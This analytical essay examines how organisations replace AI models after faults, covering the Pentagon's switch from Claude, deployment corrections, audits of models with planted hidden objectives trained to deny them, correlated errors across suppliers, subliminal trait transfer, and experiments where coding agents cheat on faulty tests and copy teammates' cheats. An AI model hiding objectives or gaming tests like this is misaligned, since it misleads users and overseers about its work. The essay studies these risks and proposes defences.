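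Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Palantir's technology chief said the switch from Claude had not hampered operations. Both men had reasons to present the switch favorably. An official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison doesn't show that the new models are worse.

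Some users lost access to a model before the switch was complete. In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model, because of the dispute. At the time, the United States and its intelligence partners were warning that advanced AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and defense against them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). An agency that loses the strongest model for a job may have to use a weaker one, however many suppliers it has.

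Michael called the reliance on a single model a mistake in itself, since any supplier might fall behind. The Pentagon now buys from several suppliers. On August 31 it added Grok and ChatGPT to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It now has some standing diversity, whereas the corn and banana industries replaced one uniform component with another. Having several contracts doesn't remove the work of switching, and it speeds up the next replacement only if staff have already tested each important system with more than one model.

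### Copies that nobody can recall

In November 2026 two US House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that if such models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

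The evidence for that estimate comes mainly from telephone equipment. The chairmen recall in their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that Congress heard warnings about the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying from them because the equipment was cheap and it worked. Years later, Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen are more cautious about AI, writing that replacing models derived from a Chinese original "can take months of work".

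A company that knows which models it runs would more plausibly need months than years to replace one. Engineers can load a new model onto the same servers, while a carrier has to send crews to its towers. The Pentagon's seven months also fit this estimate, although it was replacing a hosted model in unusually restricted systems. Replacing models throughout an economy could well take years, because nobody has a list of where they are. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies use in theirs. The chairmen found that much of this use was hard to track, and said that tracing the copies is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. Among other measures, they recommend an AI bill of materials, a record of the models inside each product. With this record, a company could start replacing a faulty model without first searching for it.

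Model copies that nobody can recall also protect their users from losing access. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that had already downloaded one could still use it, whereas the NSA's analysts could not keep a copy of Mythos 5.

Misuse is harder to fix by replacement, because people who misuse a model have no reason to install a safer version. According to the committee, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was an earlier Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months before. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

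### Plans for withdrawing a dangerous model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a procedure for emergencies well before these cases. In *Deployment corrections*, they argued that testing would never find every danger before release, so developers should prepare to restrict a model afterward. They listed five kinds of correction: blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing particular abilities, forbidding particular uses, and shutting the model down.

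In one example, somebody uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting and lets only approved customers with safety-critical needs keep the model. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has fixed the problem. In another example, attackers with a leaked rival model learn to defeat a company's safeguards. The company considers keeping its trusted customers connected, but it cuts off everyone because it decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Its most important customers then have to rely on weaker systems or on people.

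Most of the work therefore comes before the emergency. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to decide in advance what would trigger a correction and who could order it. Some corrections should happen automatically, because a person would be too slow to keep a dangerous answer from reaching a user. For others, they cited Toyota's practice of letting any assembly-line worker stop production. Developers and customers should also agree on fallbacks, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, and write them into their contracts. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated these proposals as one layer of a broader defense and added that they depend on continuous logging and monitoring.

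Developers and customers have since put several of these ideas into practice, at least in part.

| Proposal | Later example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit a dangerous model to approved users | Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release | An open-weight model had similar hacking ability within five months |
| Restrict particular abilities | Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model | The safeguard has to recognize the dangerous requests |
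| Return to an earlier model | OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o | The earlier version must not have the same fault |
| Arrange fallbacks for customers | The Pentagon now has several suppliers | It was still testing them three months after the order |

Anthropic introduced a safeguard in its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 that sends dangerous requests to a weaker model. It switches models for one request at a time, so a customer's other work continues as before and nobody has to decide to withdraw anything. But the safeguard would not be triggered if the stronger model gave subtly bad answers to ordinary questions.

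Older versions are the most useful fallback when a company is still running them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve every model it has released to the public for as long as the company exists. Like seed in a gene bank, a stored model is not ready for immediate use. Engineers would first need to find servers for it and check that it still worked with current products.

Governments have also gained a way to force a withdrawal. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Regulators already had some influence. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data-protection authority objected to it. The Commission's power is broader, but it works best on hosted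 models, since an order to the maker of an open-weight model would not affect copies already downloaded. It also does not provide a replacement, so European customers who suddenly lost a model would face the same problem as the Pentagon, but without six months' notice.

Companies may be slow to withdraw a model on their own because they could lose customers. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues, who discussed both cases, expected withdrawals to become harder as more people relied on AI for more sensitive work, and feared that careful companies would lose business to careless ones. OpenAI's rollback did not test this fear, because users were complaining about the new version and the old one was still available.

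### Which stages are slow

If a hosted model has a sound earlier version, the provider can obtain the substitute almost immediately and roll it out in about a day. Tracing a fault can also be quick if it began with a recent update. Noticing the fault took most of the time in April 2025, and a less obvious one would have taken longer to notice. Customers who have built a model into many systems spend the most time at the end of the rollout, adapting and retesting their own products. With open-weight models, finding the copies may take the longest.

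All of these replacements happened under fairly easy conditions. Sycophancy showed up in ordinary conversations, so users could report it within days. It may have seriously harmed some people in that time, but OpenAI did not estimate how many in either of its accounts. GPT-4o's retirement and the order against Anthropic were not responses to a sudden technical fault.

The military could also keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements. If it had instead discovered in February that Claude was quietly distorting intelligence reports, it would have had to trust a faulty model for several more months or do without AI in its classified systems. It would also have had to recheck the work Claude had already done.

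## Whether an AI fault would be noticed, and whether the replacement would share it

The Pentagon knew from the first day which model it had to replace, and it could reasonably expect a rival's model to work. But if a widely used model had a hidden fault, somebody would first have to notice the fault and then find a substitute that didn't share it.

### Dead plants and wrong objectives

A farmer can recognize a dead corn plant without knowing about mitochondria. Worf could also compare the sick rows in Wisconsin with healthy ones beside them, which made the cause much easier to guess. But a model with a slightly wrong objective may give good answers nearly all the time, because its developers trained it until its answers looked good. The fault shows only when the intended objective and the actual one call for different answers.

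Suppose a fault causes a bad answer in one request out of 10,000. An auditor who reads 1,000 randomly chosen answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would give 10,000 bad answers daily. The auditor may also fail to recognize a bad answer, since a single piece of poor advice looks like an ordinary mistake.

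### Audits of models with planted faults

Nobody knows which real models have hidden objectives, so researchers plant them in models and test whether other researchers can find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) taught a model about flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. They trained it to exploit some of these flaws, and it then exploited others that it had only read about. For example, the model put chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

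Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as an ordinary customer does, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to measure how much the extra access helped. The training data also included documents describing the graders' flaws, and a fault that arose by accident might leave no such evidence.

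In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviors. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every audit with ten guesses about the planted behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

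With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied text fragments for the suspect model to continue, and the continuations sometimes revealed things that the suspect model would not disclose in conversation. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best text-based tools. One that was meant to make the suspect model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

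Success also depended on the fault. Using chat alone, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of earlier automated tests, it found the deference in 41 audits and the concern for animals in 37. Because the better tool depends on the fault, an auditor who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect can't know which tool to choose.

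Repeating an audit would tend to miss the same models again, because the failures cluster. With the best tool, more than 80% of audits succeeded on models that had learned their behavior from written descriptions. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, especially after the stricter of two kinds of training against confession. Three audits would therefore tend to find the fault less often than the 93% expected if each had an independent 58% chance of success.

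Real audits are harder in one respect, because the investigator here was told that every model had a fault. But that investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

### What outside evaluators can now see

Outside evaluators have usually had about as much access as the team that failed. Until recently, they often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, argues that some of the worst dangers arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally. At that stage, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor.

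In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

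Redactions can still remove important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check which is right.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone could detect this in the models' reasoning (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation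 and similar behavior (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

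Informal conversations could help a great deal in catching subtle faults. Testers' vague unease was the best early warning about the flattering GPT-4o update, and an evaluator who could read test results but not talk to testers might have missed it.

### Rival models that make the same mistakes

Customers can also look for faults by giving the same task to another supplier's model, much as Worf compared neighboring rows of corn. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. But the comparison won't reveal a mistake that both models make.

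Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Twenty models also rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job. Their ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

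Models from the same company agreed more often on the multiple-choice questions, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different makers and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. A customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

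Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and give the same answer 80% of the time. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, and they would choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%. Chance agreement is therefore about 65.3%, and CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

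Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that CAPA, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, rose with accuracy. Their early analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not make models different enough. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models resembling themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. A model similar to the one that failed is therefore a poor choice for checking it and a doubtful replacement.

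But agreement on wrong answers does not measure shared misalignment. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading. If the answer key is wrong, the most accurate models will agree most often on the supposed error. Neither kind of agreement is evidence about the models' objectives. Two models could also share a bad objective and still make different mistakes in chemistry. Both studies predate the models of 2026. They are good evidence against assuming that models from different suppliers fail independently, but a customer can't use them to estimate how likely a rival's model is to have the same hidden objective.

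### Traits that pass through training data

Models can also acquire traits from one another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a form of this that they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the rest. Afterward the student sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal. A developer who screened the training data for references to cats would find nothing to remove.

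Cloud's team found this effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states the same condition. Some later experiments support it. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on its answers improved letter counting by about 17 percentage points in a student with the same base model. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, and a comparison model scored 9.3%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences did not pass between the Qwen and OLMo model families in either direction.

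A different base model may greatly weaken the effect without always removing it, though. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports how many students, all small models, showed a stronger preference than every comparison student. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% did, and the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, 14% did, and the typical rise was 2.5 points.

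Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests, it often disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions. It also disappeared when they retrained the entire model instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did get it with full retraining in one small model. Most of these experiments involve harmless preferences, so they are weak evidence that a complex objective would pass between models in the same way. But they give a company a reason to be wary of a replacement built on the same base model, even if the company has carefully cleaned the training data.

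### Cheating that spreads through shared work

AI agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another while they work, without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to write code just to get past the test, and to stop and explain if it could not finish the task.

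When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automated check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. In these networks, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

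In one experiment, detecting cheating did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The reviewer was the same model as the agents, so a shared base model does not always prevent one copy from recognizing another's misconduct. This case was easy because the reviewer had a clear rule and could read the code. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, the cheating rate on the first problem after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

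The models did not change during these experiments. The cheating spread through the shared record, so a company that replaced the model but kept the record might soon see the replacement cheat too. Starting again with less of the old context may help. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who had not. Fresh agents who took over with only the first agent's notes cheated on 39%. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops the copying.

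The experiments have other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, 14 of the 17 used a single model, and every task was a programming problem. But similar things have happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent's cheat spread to others through a shared library of proofs. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents sharing exploits on a message board. The foundation cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

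### Successors, older versions and other suppliers

Developers already use AI to help build its successors, which was one of Hubinger's reasons for expecting a shared fault. NPR reported that METR's assessment found Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. A model can influence its successor by writing training examples, grading answers or helping to design the tests. If the model has a blind spot, its successor may inherit both the blind spot and tests that miss it.

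Still, suppliers and versions differ. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. After seeing one accepted cheat, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 96% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 86%. A company with this problem would therefore have gained little by going back to GPT-4.1 but a great deal by changing suppliers. The same choice could be wrong for another fault. Vaid cites a different 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

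Rolling back GPT-4o worked because the flattery came from the latest update. If it had come from the base model, every version built on that model could have had the same problem. To know how far back to roll, developers need records of which models contributed data, grading or code to which others.

Keeping several alternatives helps only if they don't all share the fault. Suppose a company has three alternatives, each with a 60% chance of sharing it. If those chances are independent, all three share the fault with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If the alternatives always fail together, the probability is 60%. The table adds a case in between, where there is a 30% chance of a common cause that affects every alternative, and any other faults are independent.

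| How the faults are related | All three alternatives share it | All six alternatives share it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21.6% | 4.7% |
| 30% chance of a common cause | 35.5% | 30.4% |
| Always together | 60% | 60% |

With a common cause, doubling the number of alternatives barely helps, because the risk stays at 30% or more however many there are. Adding one unrelated model helps much more. If it had a 20% chance of sharing the fault, independent of the others, it would cut the risk in the middle row from 35.5% to about 7%.

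The table also assumes that people can tell which alternative is sound. If their audits miss a fault that all the alternatives share, they may switch from one faulty model to another.

### What a deliberately different reserve would need

An AI reserve should differ from the main model wherever faults are likely to arise. Niigata's breeders had an easier task, because they knew which disease they feared and which genes resisted it. An AI developer doesn't know where the next fault will come from, so the reserve needs a separate base model, training data that excludes the main model's output, and different methods for shaping its behavior. People other than the main model's developers should write the reserve's tests. A reserve made by fine-tuning the main model would be much cheaper, but it could share any fault in the base model.

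The replacement model's developers would also have to keep it separate from the main model. If they later trained it on the main model's answers, the two would gradually become more alike. Older models are useful here because they predate the newest ones, although they may share a base model with their successors. For the most essential work, ordinary software and trained staff are the safest fallback because neither inherits a language model's objectives, but they can handle only part of the load.

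Outside auditors would need to examine the reserve's internal workings and training data before an emergency. Engineers would need to test it in the products it might have to run, both alone and with other agents, because an agent that is honest alone may cheat in a team. A switch should also restore the agents' shared files from a copy made before the fault appeared, since the reserve might otherwise learn faulty behavior from the old model's records.

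Most of an ordinary customer's cost would be testing. For the company with 40 products that each need three days of an engineer's time, testing the reserve every three months would take 480 working days a year, or a little more than two full-time engineers. The company would also have to pay for servers, or for a supplier's promise to provide them at short notice. Even a reserve that works in tests would be little use if every other customer needed the same servers on the same day.

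Few customers could afford to train a separate base model as a reserve, so a large developer, a group of companies or a government would have to pay for it. The reserve would probably be weaker than the best models for sale. Competition alone may not produce one, for the same reason it seldom restores crop diversity.

Everyday use could recover part of the reserve's cost. A company could have the reserve check a sample of the main model's work, and people could investigate when the two disagreed. The reserve would then serve as a comparison, something like Worf's healthy row of corn. The results of Goel and colleagues suggest that a dissimilar model would also be a fairer judge than a similar one. Regular use would keep the reserve in working order too.

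Whether a reserve is worth the money depends on how likely it is to be free of the shared fault. Suppose it costs 2% of what the company earns from AI each year, and a serious shared fault occurs once in 20 years. The company then spends 40% of one year's AI earnings on the reserve between faults. If the reserve is certain to be free of the fault, it breaks even by preventing an outage of about five months. If it has a 40% chance of sharing the fault, the outage would have to last about eight months for the reserve to break even, slightly longer than the Pentagon took to replace Claude.
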